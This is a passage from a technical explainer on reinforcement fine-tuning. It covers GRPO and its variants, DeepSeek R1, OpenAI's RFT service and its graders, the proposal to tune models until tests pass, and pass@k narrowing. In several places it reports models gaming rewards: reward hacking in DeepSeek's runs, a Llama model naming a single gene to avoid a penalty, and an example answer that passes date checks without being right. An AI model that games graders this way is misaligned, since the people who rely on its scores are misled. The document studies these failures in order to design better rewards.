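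The effect is easiest to see in an imaginary model that has a single weight w and answers correctly with probability σ(w), where σ is the function that reward models use. A success rate of 25% corresponds to w = −1.10. The gradient of the log probability is 0.75 for a correct answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. Averaging advantage times gradient over the eight rollouts gives (2 × 1.73 × 0.75 + 6 × 0.58 × 0.25)/8 = 0.433. With a step size of 0.5, w rises by 0.22 and the success rate goes from 25% to about 29%.

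The average in this example equals the standard deviation of the rewards. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a similar result for a model of any size. When rewards are 0 or 1, and before clipping and the KL penalty have any effect, the update is the standard deviation times the difference between the average gradients of the correct and incorrect rollouts. With k correct rollouts out of G, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, which reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half the rollouts are correct.

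In a real language model, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If a correct response contains a pointless detour, the update makes the detour more likely too. Failed attempts cancel or reverse this effect only if they contain the detour at least as often, which becomes apparent only over many rollouts.

### Groups that give no signal

If all eight rollouts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the prompt affects the weights only through the KL penalty. For a prompt with success rate p and G rollouts, the probability of this happening is p^G + (1 − p)^G. At a success rate of 5%, the chance that all eight rollouts fail is 0.95^8, or 66%. With sixteen rollouts, as DeepSeek used, it is 44%.

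Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with records of how often a small Llama model solved each one in 64 attempts. With groups of eight attempts, 44% of the problems would give no signal on average, and with groups of 64, 17% still would. The model had failed all 64 attempts on 4.0% of the problems and succeeded in all 64 on 7.2%. An eval made up of very hard or very easy tasks can therefore be good for ranking models but nearly useless for training one.

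### Where a KL penalty stops the model

The policy gradient gives the direction of each step. For a plain objective, average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, it is also possible to work out where the steps would end. Consider moving a tiny amount of probability to response o. The gain in the objective, per unit of probability, is

r(o) − β log[π(o)/π_ref(o)] − β

where π(o) is the response's current probability and π_ref(o) its probability under the reference model. At the optimum this value must be the same for every response that has any probability, because otherwise shifting probability from one response to another would raise the objective. So log[π(o)/π_ref(o)] equals r(o)/β plus a constant, and

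π*(o) = π_ref(o) × exp(r(o)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best model multiplies each old probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. Direct preference optimization uses the same formula in reverse, to calculate rewards from changes in probability.

For example, suppose a model is right 10% of the time, β is 0.5, and the reward is 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones. The factor is e², or 7.39, for correct responses and 1 for wrong ones. The weighted amounts are 0.1 × 7.39 = 0.739 and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the new success rate is 0.739/1.639, or 45%. A starting rate of 50% would become 88%, and a rate of 1% would become 7%. A rate of 0% would stay at 0%, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.

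A language model gives every token some probability, so its success rate is never exactly zero, but a rate of one in a billion would rise only to about seven in a billion. In practice, training also fails in such cases because no rollout ever succeeds. Researchers still disagree about whether this kind of training can create an ability the model lacked.

The formula also shows that a checker of final answers doesn't change the relative probabilities of two correct responses to the same prompt, because both gain the factor 7.39. If a lucky guess was twice as common as a sound derivation before training, it is still twice as common at the optimum.

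Actual GRPO runs depart from this formula because dividing by the standard deviation changes the reward's weight from prompt to prompt, training stops before it reaches the optimum, and the reference model may change during the run. With R1-Zero's β of 0.001, the factor would be e to the power of 1,000, so in practice the penalty did not limit the final success rate.

### R1-Zero, trained by checking programs alone

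DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, which has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. It skipped SFT because it hypothesized that examples written by people would restrict how the model learned to reason. It used a short template to tell the model to write its reasoning first and then its answer, each between its own markers.

The reward had two parts with equal weight. The accuracy reward came from programs that compared the final answer of a mathematics problem with the correct one, or ran the model's code on test cases. The model earned the format reward by putting its reasoning between the right markers. DeepSeek didn't use reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that they were prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what the score was meant to measure. It also left mathematical proofs out of the data because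 they were too hard to check. However, it included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions graded only on the chosen option, which have the same weakness as the rhombus problem in ReFT.

Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each. Over 10,400 steps, the model learned from about 5.3 million rollouts. DeepSeek estimated the computing cost at $202,000, based on rental prices and not counting the base model.

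DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students in which every answer is a whole number. The model's average accuracy on single attempts rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's, and taking the most common of 16 answers gave 86.7%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and took place before the base model's training data ended, so some of its problems may have been in that data. R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on a 2024 Chinese olympiad, which is stronger evidence because the contest took place after the data ended. DeepSeek also removed text that overlapped with its tests, although it concedes that its method can't catch paraphrases.

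Responses became longer as training went on, although the reward did not depend on length. DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. In one response, the model interrupted an algebraic derivation with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and began again.

Nobody wrote examples for R1-Zero to copy, and DeepSeek presents its reasoning as something the model developed on its own. But the base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek acknowledges in the preprint that some web pages in the training data contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. Such text could have supplied the habits that the reward reinforced. The word "wait" became common only after step 8,000, and at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, which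 caused a jump in both length and accuracy. Some of the change may have come from the higher limit.

### The repairs that produced R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a solution. The accuracy reward was the same in either language. The model was also poor at tasks outside its training, and on IFEval it followed all the instructions in only 46.6% of prompts. DeepSeek built R1 in four stages to correct these problems.

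1. **First SFT.** DeepSeek collected correct, readable solutions from R1-Zero for several thousand prompts. People and another model rewrote them in a conversational style, and DeepSeek trained the base model on the results.
2. **First RL.** The model trained with GRPO on reasoning tasks. An extra reward equal to the share of words in the right language discouraged mixing.
3. **Second SFT.** The model from the previous stage wrote many solutions, and DeepSeek kept the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. It added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and trained the base model again from the beginning on the combined set.
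4. **Second RL.** For 1,700 steps, the model trained on rewards from checking programs. In the last 400 steps, DeepSeek added general prompts scored by reward models for helpfulness and safety.

The third stage started again from the base model, so R1 did not inherit the weight changes from the first RL stage. That stage affected R1 only through the solutions that the earlier model had written.

| Score (%) | R1-Zero | First SFT | First RL | Second SFT | R1 |
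|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Chinese olympiad 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| ArenaHard (chat, judged by GPT-4) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The first SFT stage taught the model to follow instructions but lowered its AIME score by 19 points, most of which the first RL stage restored. The finished R1 scored about half a problem higher than R1-Zero on AIME, but still scored lower on the olympiad and GPQA Diamond. Making the reasoning readable apparently reduced some scores. In a separate test on a smaller model, the language reward kept responses in one language, left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores.

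Some of the 17-point gain on ArenaHard in the last stage may be specific to that kind of test. To train the reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek had its older model DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of responses using ArenaHard's judging prompt. The test used the same prompt with a different judge. DeepSeek used the helpfulness reward for only 400 steps because longer training with it led to reward hacking.

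### What later methods changed in GRPO

Other laboratories had trouble reproducing these results. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University trained the open model Qwen2.5-32B with GRPO and scored 30% on AIME 2024, where DeepSeek had scored 47% with the same model. *DAPO* (2025) describes the changes that raised their score to 50%, in half as many training steps as DeepSeek.

The largest gain, from 42% to 50%, came from dynamic sampling. The software generates groups of rollouts, discarding any group in which all succeed or all fail, until it has a full batch. This requires extra rollouts, so the comparison by training steps somewhat understates the computation DAPO used.

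DAPO also raised the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and left the lower one unchanged. Under the old limit (ε = 0.2), a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to nearly 1, but one with a probability of 0.01 can reach only 0.012 before it drops out of the update. Rare tokens therefore stay rare while common ones become near-certain, and the rollouts become almost identical. If a token that started at 0.01 hit the new limit ten times in a row, its probability would rise to 0.118 instead of 0.062. Guo and colleagues later reported an ε of 10 for R1's first RL stage, which let a token become eleven times as likely and set no lower limit.

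DAPO also corrected how GRPO handles response length. GRPO first averages over the tokens in each rollout, so a token in a 10,000-token response counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token response. It therefore only weakly penalizes long stretches of repetition or gibberish in a failed attempt. DAPO gives every token the same weight, which raised the score by only one point but kept response lengths under better control. Some of the increase in response length in earlier GRPO runs may have come from GRPO's averaging rather than better reasoning.

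The remaining gains came from handling responses cut off at the length limit differently. GRPO had scored them as failures even when the reasoning was sound. Ignoring them raised the AIME score from 30% to 36%, and a penalty that grew gradually as a response approached the limit added another three points. The researchers measured every change on the same 30 AIME problems, so AIME served as a validation set and the final 50% is probably a little too high.

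DAPO dropped the KL penalty because a model that learns long reasoning has to move far from its starting point. Others followed, including *AgentMath* (2025) and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which both train models to use tools in mathematics. Without the penalty, the optimum is a model that succeeds every time on every prompt where success is possible, and nothing in the objective protects its other skills.

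Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", also removes the averaging over length, and it stops dividing by the standard deviation. In the contract example, the advantages become +0.75 and −0.25. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much influence each prompt has. A group with one success in eight has 66% of the effect of an evenly split group under GRPO, and 44% under Dr. GRPO. Liu and colleagues, who proposed Dr. GRPO in 2025, regarded GRPO's extra weight on very hard and very easy prompts as a bias.

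Bay and Yearick's simulation suggests that this bias can be useful. They gave each of 6,000 imaginary prompts its own single weight and trained them for 150 steps. The hardest quarter of the prompts reached an average success rate of 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. DAPO's dynamic sampling was the fastest but needed 3.5 times as many rollouts. The simulation leaves out that all prompts share the same weights in a real model, so learning one can help or harm another.

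Two other methods from 2025 changed the ratio ρ. Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), from Alibaba's Qwen team, replaces the separate token ratios with their geometric mean over the whole response, and clips whole responses instead of tokens. This fits the reward better, since the grader also scores whole responses, and it averages out errors in individual tokens. Clipped importance sampling policy optimization (CISPO), from MiniMax, caps a token's ratio when it passes the limit but keeps the token in the update, whereas GRPO drops it. This matters most for rare words that change the direction of an argument, such as "however", because they are among the most likely to hit the limit.

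### When sampling and training software disagree

All these methods rely on knowing how likely the model was to produce each token. In practice, developers use one program to generate rollouts quickly and another to calculate gradients. Both load the same weights, but rounding errors like those behind Thinking Machines' 80 answers about Richard Feynman make their probabilities slightly different. The rollouts therefore come from a slightly different model than the one used to calculate the gradient, and the ratio ρ differs from 1 at the first update, when it should be exactly 1.

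The average error is small, but *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the difference in probability for a single token can reach 1.0, which means one program gives the token a probability of about 1 and the other about 0. Ordinary clipping doesn't solve the problem because it was designed for gradual changes in the weights.

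The mismatch became more serious as reasoning grew longer and mixture-of-experts models spread. If the two programs typically differ by 1% on each token, in random directions, the errors over 30,000 tokens add up to about √30,000 × 1%, or 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, so the probability of the whole response could easily be wrong by a factor of five or six. Mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V3, use only some of their weights for each token. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a tiny rounding difference can change which groups of weights, called experts, such a model selects, and the two programs then run different calculations.

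One remedy is to correct the gradient. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes two ways to do this, both using the ratio of the training program's probability for a token to the sampling program's. Truncated importance sampling multiplies the token's gradient by this ratio, which is typically capped at 2. Masked importance sampling ignores any token whose ratio is above the cap. If the sampling program gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the training program gives it 0.3, the ratio is 3, so the first method doubles the token's gradient and the second ignores the token. Correcting each token separately still leaves some bias, because the earlier tokens in the response also came from the wrong distribution. Correcting the whole response at once would remove the bias in theory, but over thousands of tokens the ratio varies too much to use.

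Corrections to the gradient also don't help users, who get answers from the sampling program. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) points out that weights tuned for one program are not necessarily the best for the other, and proposes a number format that rounds more finely. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) goes further and makes the two programs' probabilities identical to the last bit. In a training run on GSM8K, accuracy reached 73% with this method, compared with 60% for the standard setup and 68% for a partial fix. The experiment was small and used one easy set of problems, but the 13-point gain over the standard setup is larger than most of the gains from DAPO's changes to the algorithm.

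The problem was still open in late 2026. In October, *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) proposed making the two programs round at the same points in the calculation. In the December lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) devoted one of four parts to the mismatch and described RL at the leading laboratories as mostly a problem of engineering, stability and speed.

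## Reinforcement fine-tuning as a service, and the proposal to tune until tests pass

Running GRPO requires access to a model's weights, suitable hardware and specialised software. In December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI announced a service that would run this kind of training for other organisations, using tasks and a grader they supplied. OpenAI began closing the service in 2026, but its guides show in detail how a company's testing tools became training tools.

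### The research programme of December 2024

In a livestream on 6 December 2024, OpenAI presented RFT as a research programme for universities, researchers and companies. A public launch was due in the first quarter of 2025, according to a post quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI's new AI Reinforcement Fine-Tuning could transform how scientists use its models*.

The demonstration was about rare genetic diseases. A computational biologist from Berkeley Lab and his colleagues had compiled about 1,100 cases from published medical reports. Each case listed the patient's symptoms, some symptoms the patient did not have, and the gene responsible, which only the grader saw. The model had to list the genes that might be responsible, most likely first. OpenAI's grader scored the list 1 if the right gene came first, about 0.7 if it came second, and less the further down it was. The training and validation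 cases had no correct genes in common, so the model could not do well in validation by memorising which symptoms go with which gene.

Tuning raised the share of cases in which the small reasoning model o1-mini put the right gene first from 17% to 31%, compared with 25% for the larger o1. There were about 200 cases, so each percentage has a standard error of about three points. The gain over o1-mini is clear, but the lead over o1 could be luck. The highest figure in The Decoder's *OpenAI unveils Reinforcement Fine-Tuning to build specialized AI models for complex domains* is 45%, for the right gene appearing anywhere on the list, so the tuned model left it off in more than half of the cases. The biologist said he had no fair comparison with existing tools, which normally work from the patient's DNA sequence.

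Lambert, whose team had released Tülu 3 a few weeks earlier, wrote in his newsletter Interconnects that OpenAI's method used the same data format and type of optimiser as RLVR. *OpenAI's Reinforcement Finetuning and RL for the masses* also traces the graders to methods for evaluating models. Meta, for example, had scored Llama 3.1 on MATH by combining a Python program with a language model that judged the harder expressions. OpenAI was now letting customers build similar graders for training.

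Lambert was surprised that OpenAI trusted the training to work on data it had never seen. A year earlier, he had heard of labs that started several copies of an RL run and continued only the ones that did not crash. He also speculated that customers' tasks could help OpenAI train its next reasoning models. When the service opened to the public, OpenAI offered a 50% discount to customers who shared their data.

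*Recreating OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning demo with Llama models* (2025) tried a similar task with open tools. The model received the name of a disease and a list of genes from one region of DNA, and had to rank the genes by how likely each was to cause the disease. GRPO training on about 600 examples took 12 hours and cost about $50. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model ranked the right gene first in 24% of about 270 test examples before training and 50% after, about the same as a Llama model nine times its size.

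However, a better prompt could have produced more than half of that gain. In 36% of cases, the untuned model used up its space on reasoning before listing any genes. Telling it to keep its reasoning to 200 words raised its score from 24% to 38% without any training.

### The five steps of a job

The public launch came in May 2025, later than planned. OpenAI opened RFT to organisations whose identity it had verified, for a single model, o4-mini. A job had five steps:

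1. **Write a grader.** It could be a string check, the customer's own Python program, a language model with scoring instructions, or a combination.
2. **Upload the tasks.** Each line of the file held a prompt and whatever reference answers the grader needed. A second file held the validation tasks.
3. **Start the job.** After a safety check of the data, OpenAI's software sampled several responses to each prompt, graded them and updated the weights with a policy gradient.
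4. **Monitor the results.** The customer followed the average reward, tested checkpoints, and revised the data or the grader if necessary.
5. **Deploy the model.** The customer's software could call the tuned model in the same way as any other OpenAI model.

OpenAI recommended starting with between several dozen and a few hundred examples, and accepted up to 50,000.

The graders in the first step were the same ones that OpenAI offered in its evals product, so a company that had already written an eval for renewal dates could use its grader unchanged as the reward. Every RFT job also created an eval automatically. At each validation step, OpenAI saved the prompts, responses and scores as a new run of that eval, which let the customer see how the model's answer to a given question changed during training. OpenAI's Pioneers programme, for companies building products in specialised fields, offered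 help with both domain-specific evals and tuned models.

The score customers watched during training came from the same grader used to train the model. OpenAI warned that a high validation score could mean the model had learned to exploit the grader, and told customers to read a representative set of responses before deploying the model. It also suggested using the saved runs to find answers the grader had scored too leniently or too harshly.

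### A grader for security questionnaires

OpenAI's worked example is a model that answers customers' questions about the security of a fictional company, Copernicus. For each question, the model returns a label ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and a short explanation. One question is whether Copernicus encrypts data in transit. The company's policy mentions encryption of stored data but not of data in transit, so the right label is "needs review".

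The grader has two parts. A string check scores the label 1 or 0. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the policy and a reference explanation and gives the model's explanation a score from 0 to 1. The reward is

reward = 0.5 × label + 0.5 × explanation

| Label | Explanation score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 |
| Right | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Right | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | 1 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | 0.25 |

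A wrong label with a perfect explanation receives the same reward as a right label with a worthless one. For a company that fills in questionnaires automatically, the wrong label is much worse. A wrong "yes" means telling a customer that Copernicus encrypts data when nobody has confirmed it, while a poor explanation is mostly a nuisance.

An attempt's score affects the model differently depending on how its other attempts at the same question scored, at least in methods like GRPO that compare attempts (OpenAI did not name its algorithm). Suppose four attempts all have the wrong label and earn 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. The average is 0.25, so the attempt that earned 0.5 has a positive advantage, and the update makes the whole response more likely, including its wrong label. If the other three attempts had the right label and earned 0.875 each, the average would be 0.78 and the update would make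 the same response less likely. Over many attempts, the formula still favours right labels, but it trains the model on a reward that gives the explanation half the credit, even when the explanation supports the wrong conclusion.

Changing the reward to label × (0.5 + 0.5 × explanation) would fix this. A right label with a 0.75 explanation would still earn 0.875, but any wrong label would earn 0. However, a group of attempts with only wrong labels would then give no signal, even if some had much better explanations than others.

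In the sample scores that OpenAI's scoring instructions give for the explanation, the true statement that Copernicus follows the European privacy law GDPR earns 0.75 because it omits where to find the documents. The statement that Copernicus may comply but doesn't provide documentation earns 0.5, although the policy says Copernicus does provide it. Training on such scores would give a model a good incentive to add detail but only a modest one to avoid false claims.

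### When OpenAI expected RFT to work

OpenAI listed several conditions for success and recommended running an eval before tuning to see whether a task met them.

The model must already succeed sometimes, but not always. If it always succeeds or always fails, training has no signal, just as GRPO has none when every answer in a group gets the same score. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases*, the best candidates are tasks on which experts consistently agree but current models struggle.

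Experts must agree on the answer when they work independently, with the same instructions and information as the model. Otherwise the reference answers are partly arbitrary, and so is the reward. Suppose a type of contract question has two plausible readings, and 20% of the reference answers follow the wrong one. The right reading earns the reward 80% of the time and the wrong one 20%, so the gap in average reward is 0.6 instead of 1. If 40% of the references are wrong, the gap shrinks to 0.2, and detecting it during training takes many more attempts.

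OpenAI's own security example seems to fail this condition. In the sample data, the prompt contains only the question, and the policy appears only in the grader's instructions. An expert who had never seen the policy could only guess whether Copernicus has a dedicated security team. The data is meant to illustrate the format, but a customer who copied it would be training the model to guess the contents of a document it can't read.

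The answer must also be hard to guess, because a lucky guess reinforces whatever reasoning came before it. In the rhombus problem in ReFT, for example, the model got the area wrong and still picked the right option. OpenAI suggests adding more categories or replacing multiple choice with short open answers. It also advises balancing the data, since a model can do well on a lopsided set by always giving the most common label. Four of the six sample security questions are labeled "yes", and none is labeled "no".

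Finally, OpenAI recommends a score that rises gradually as answers improve rather than a pass/fail score. A graded score can rank eight wrong answers, whereas a pass/fail score gives all eight a zero. The evidence from the Llama experiment is mixed. One version of the model earned 1 for putting the right gene first, 1/2 for second place, 1/3 for third and so on. Another earned 1 for first place and 0 for anything else. The two versions put the right gene first about equally often, but the graded version, whose reward measured ranking, put it in the top five more often.

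More elaborate scores also create more loopholes. In early runs with a smaller Llama model, the score penalized unnecessary text in the list of genes. The model learned to avoid the penalty by naming a single gene, although the task was to rank genes.

### Results that customers reported

OpenAI launched the service with success stories from early customers, which VentureBeat's *You can now fine-tune your enterprise's own version of OpenAI's o4-mini* summarised:

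| Company | Task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Accordance | Tax analysis | 39% improvement in accuracy |
| Ambience Healthcare | Assigning medical codes | 12 points above physicians |
| Harvey | Finding passages to cite in legal documents | 20% improvement in F1 |
| Runloop | Writing code for the payment service Stripe | 12% improvement |
| Milo | Scheduling | 25 points more accurate in complex cases |
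| SafetyKit | Content moderation | F1 up from 86% to 90% |

F1 combines the share of the model's findings that are correct with the share of all correct findings that it made. The companies reported all of these results themselves, and OpenAI chose which ones to publicise. Several are hard to interpret without a starting score. For example, a 39% improvement on 50% accuracy could mean a final accuracy of 89% or about 70%. SafetyKit's result is the only one in the list with scores from before and after tuning, and its four-point gain is the smallest.

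The best-described test is from Ambience Healthcare (2025), whose software writes notes on medical visits and suggests codes from ICD-10, the standard list of diagnoses. The company assembled complex cases from several specialties and had at least four expert clinicians agree on the codes for each. It compared the tuned model with 18 board-certified physicians and reported a relative improvement of 27% over them. If this and the 12 points describe the same test, the physicians scored about 44% and the model about 56%.

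Using a panel to set the reference answers fits OpenAI's condition that experts agree. But comparing the tuned model with physicians does not show how much RFT contributed. Measuring that requires o4-mini's score before tuning, and the announcement includes neither that score nor the number of cases. The OpenAI Startup Fund is one of Ambience's investors.

Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, reported that its tuned model matched GPT-4o in accuracy and responded faster. A smaller model that does one task as well as a larger one can be useful to a business even if it doesn't improve on the best existing results.

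### TensorZero's comparison with supervised fine-tuning

OpenAI charged $100 per hour of training, plus the usual price of any OpenAI model that did the grading. Jesson, in *Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?*, tested whether the results justified the price. His company, TensorZero, makes tools for both RFT and SFT, so it has a commercial interest in tuning but no obvious reason to favour one method. He used RFT to tune o4-mini and SFT to tune GPT-4.1 mini on three public benchmarks:

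| Task | Examples used for RFT | Cost of RFT | Estimated cost with all examples | Effect of RFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting names from news text | 10 | $65 | $134 (127 examples) | Better than before tuning |
| Programming in a terminal | 17 | $169 | $401 (237 examples) | Better than before tuning |
| Customer service for a shop | 23 | $202 | $10,591 (3,866 examples) | Worse than before tuning |

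On the first task, SFT with all 127 examples cost 41 cents and beat RFT with ten examples. The finished model was also 11 times cheaper to run and three times faster. Jesson notes that the task was difficult mostly because of the expected format and the edge cases, not because names were hard to recognise, and SFT is good at teaching a format.

SFT made the model worse at programming, while RFT improved it with examples from only two conversations. A long programming task can be solved in many ways, which may be why copying a few successful solutions did not help. In customer service, SFT did better than RFT, which left the model below its starting point.

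RFT costs so much because the model makes many attempts at each example. In the name-extraction job, the grader read 7.3 million tokens for a training set of ten examples. Judging by the length of the instructions, each grading took roughly a thousand tokens, so the grader must have scored several thousand answers. Jesson's jobs made only two or three passes over the data, apparently with many attempts in each, whereas Lambert had expected RFT to make hundreds or thousands of passes over a small data set.

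The comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model, because the two methods started from different models. The RFT training sets also had fewer than the several dozen examples that OpenAI recommends. Jesson could not use the full sets because OpenAI's safety check rejected them for RFT, even though the same data passed for SFT. He had to try several random selections before the check accepted one, and the rejected data included ordinary newspaper text.

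The failure in customer service may be due to the grader, a language model that compared each reply with one from a successful conversation. Its instructions listed a reply equal to the reference under both 1 and 0.5, so such a reply could earn either score. It also scored replies one at a time, whereas a customer cares whether the whole conversation solves the problem. Jesson himself did not identify a cause, because testing different graders and settings would have cost tens of thousands of dollars. He concluded that RFT was not yet worth the price for most uses.

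This evidence is more useful than the success stories for customers choosing between the methods in 2025, because it includes a failure and a cheaper alternative. But three small jobs can't show how well RFT works with a few hundred good examples and a carefully tested grader.

### Wampler's proposal to tune until the tests pass

OpenAI's customers used RFT to improve a model on a task. Dean Wampler, a software engineer at IBM Research and the AI Alliance, had been considering a larger change that would make tuning an ordinary part of writing software.

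Wampler (2024) started from test-driven development, in which a programmer writes a test for a new feature, writes code until the test passes, and then tidies the code while older tests catch regressions (features that have stopped working). In *Can We Make Model Alignment a Software Engineering Process?*, a talk from September 2024, he asked whether developers could tune models in the same small steps. Most teams tuned a model once, on a large and loosely organised collection of data, and had trouble telling whether the new version was better.

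Wampler's example of a better process was InstructLab, an open-source project from IBM and Red Hat. Developers sort the desired skills into a tree of topics and write a few questions and answers for each. The software generates more examples from these and tunes a small version of the model on a laptop. When the developers are satisfied, they submit the new questions and answers, and a server repeats the process with larger models. Wampler's main criticism was that the testing made it easy for a developer who added a new topic to miss a regression in an older one.

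In *Generative AI*, Wampler (2025) described ways to test software that contains a language model. One was the "unit benchmark", a large set of examples covering one narrow behaviour, such as turning a common kind of question into a database query. By January 2025 he had a more radical suggestion, asking whether developers should start "coercing" a model's behaviour instead of verifying it afterwards. In his revised cycle, the developer writes a unit benchmark for the new behaviour and tunes the model until the benchmark passes. The rest of the application would still have ordinary tests.

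The idea became a chapter of the AI Alliance's guide to testing. A short version, *From Testing to Training*, connects it to RFT and points out that the grader in RFT does the same job as the checking code in a test. The 2026 text, *From Testing to Tuning*, is more cautious and says developers would still need tests to find out when a model needs tuning and how well the tuning worked. They would also have to rerun older tests automatically after every round of tuning to look for regressions.

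The proposal needs these regression tests because new weights can change the model's behaviour on any prompt. The chapter repeats a claim from one of Lambert's slides that RFT reliably improves chosen skills "without degradation on other tasks", but Tülu 3's safety scores fell slightly during the same kind of training.

### Why a good test can be a bad reward

Tuning until the tests pass also changes what makes a good test. Many simple checks work well for measurement, even if none of them proves that an answer is right. A developer could check that a renewal date is in the proper format, is later than the start of the contract, and falls on the same day of the year. A model that was never trained on these checks will usually pass all three only if it has read the contract.

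The same checks are nearly useless as rewards. For the contract that began on 1 March 2025, the answer "2099-03-01" passes all three. Training would push the model toward such answers because they earn full marks and are easier to produce than the right one. A developer who plans to train on evals therefore needs a few that are very hard to game rather than many rough ones, and should expect to spend much more time on each. The rough checks are still useful for finding regressions if the developer keeps them out of the reward. Requests from real users are another good source of tests, since they include situations nobody thought to write down.

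This is a problem for the AI Alliance's suggestion that developers reuse what they build for tuning in their regression tests. If the tests use the same tasks as the tuning, a high score shows only that training worked. New tasks scored by the same grader are a better test, but they can't reveal a flaw in the grader that the model has learned to exploit.

"Until the benchmark passes" also needs a definition. Wampler asked in January 2025 what score should count as a pass, and left the question open. Suppose the pass mark is 90 out of 100 and the model's true success rate is 85%. The model has about a 10% chance of passing by luck. If the developer tunes and tests it ten times without improving it, and the results are independent, it has about a 65% chance of passing at least once.

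The AI Alliance describes the chapter as speculation and says that tuning in small steps is still partly a research topic. The sections on experiments to try and on how tuning would fit into the development cycle contain only notes about what to add, and the discussion of graders still lacks an example. Wampler also worried in 2024 that tuning a model for every change to a program might be too expensive. At Jesson's prices, a team that made ten such changes a week would have spent $650 to $2,000 a week on RFT, with no more than 23 training examples per change.

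## What reinforcement fine-tuning adds to a model and what it disturbs

RFT usually makes a model succeed more often at a task if the grader gives high scores only to good answers. Researchers disagree about whether RFT gives the model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably. The answer matters to a company hoping RFT will help a model that nearly always fails at a task. RFT also changes weights that the model uses for other tasks, so it can make the model worse at them.

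### How pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls

Reinforcement fine-tuning can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve at all. Suppose an eval tests whether a model can find the renewal dates of two contracts. In the first, the renewal date is the start date plus the term. The second counts its term from a delivery date in an annex. Before training, the model gets the first right in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%, so its pass@1 is 16%. Given 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both, since the chance of missing the second every time is 0.98^256, or about 0.6%.

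If training uses groups of eight attempts, 85% of the groups for the second contract contain no correct answer and give no signal. Nearly all the groups for the first contract give a signal, but they reinforce counting from the start date, which is wrong for the second. Suppose success rises to 90% on the first contract and falls to 0.1% on the second. Averaged over the two contracts, pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 61%, even though the grader made no mistakes.

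### Yue and colleagues' test of the base model

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. They compared RLVR-trained models with the models that the training had started from, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. To estimate pass@k for a problem, they sampled n answers, counted the c correct ones and calculated

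pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n are all wrong. With one correct answer in four, for example, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

In one experiment, they trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection:

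| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems (%) | Pass@256, training problems (%) | Pass@1, test problems (%) | Pass@256, test problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the test problems, pass@1 nearly tripled, while pass@256 fell by about five points, or roughly 43 problems. The first 150 training steps produced most of the gain in pass@1 with almost no drop in pass@256. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4.

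The same narrowing appears in the lists of problems that models solve before and after tuning. On AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its tuned version solved 19 of those and no others. In a sample of programming problems, a starting model solved 23, and its tuned version solved 19 of those and one other.

With hundreds of attempts, a model can also reach the right number by luck. To check, the researchers read the solutions to the GSM8K problems that each model rarely solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the tuned model for 23 of its 25. Guessing is even less likely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

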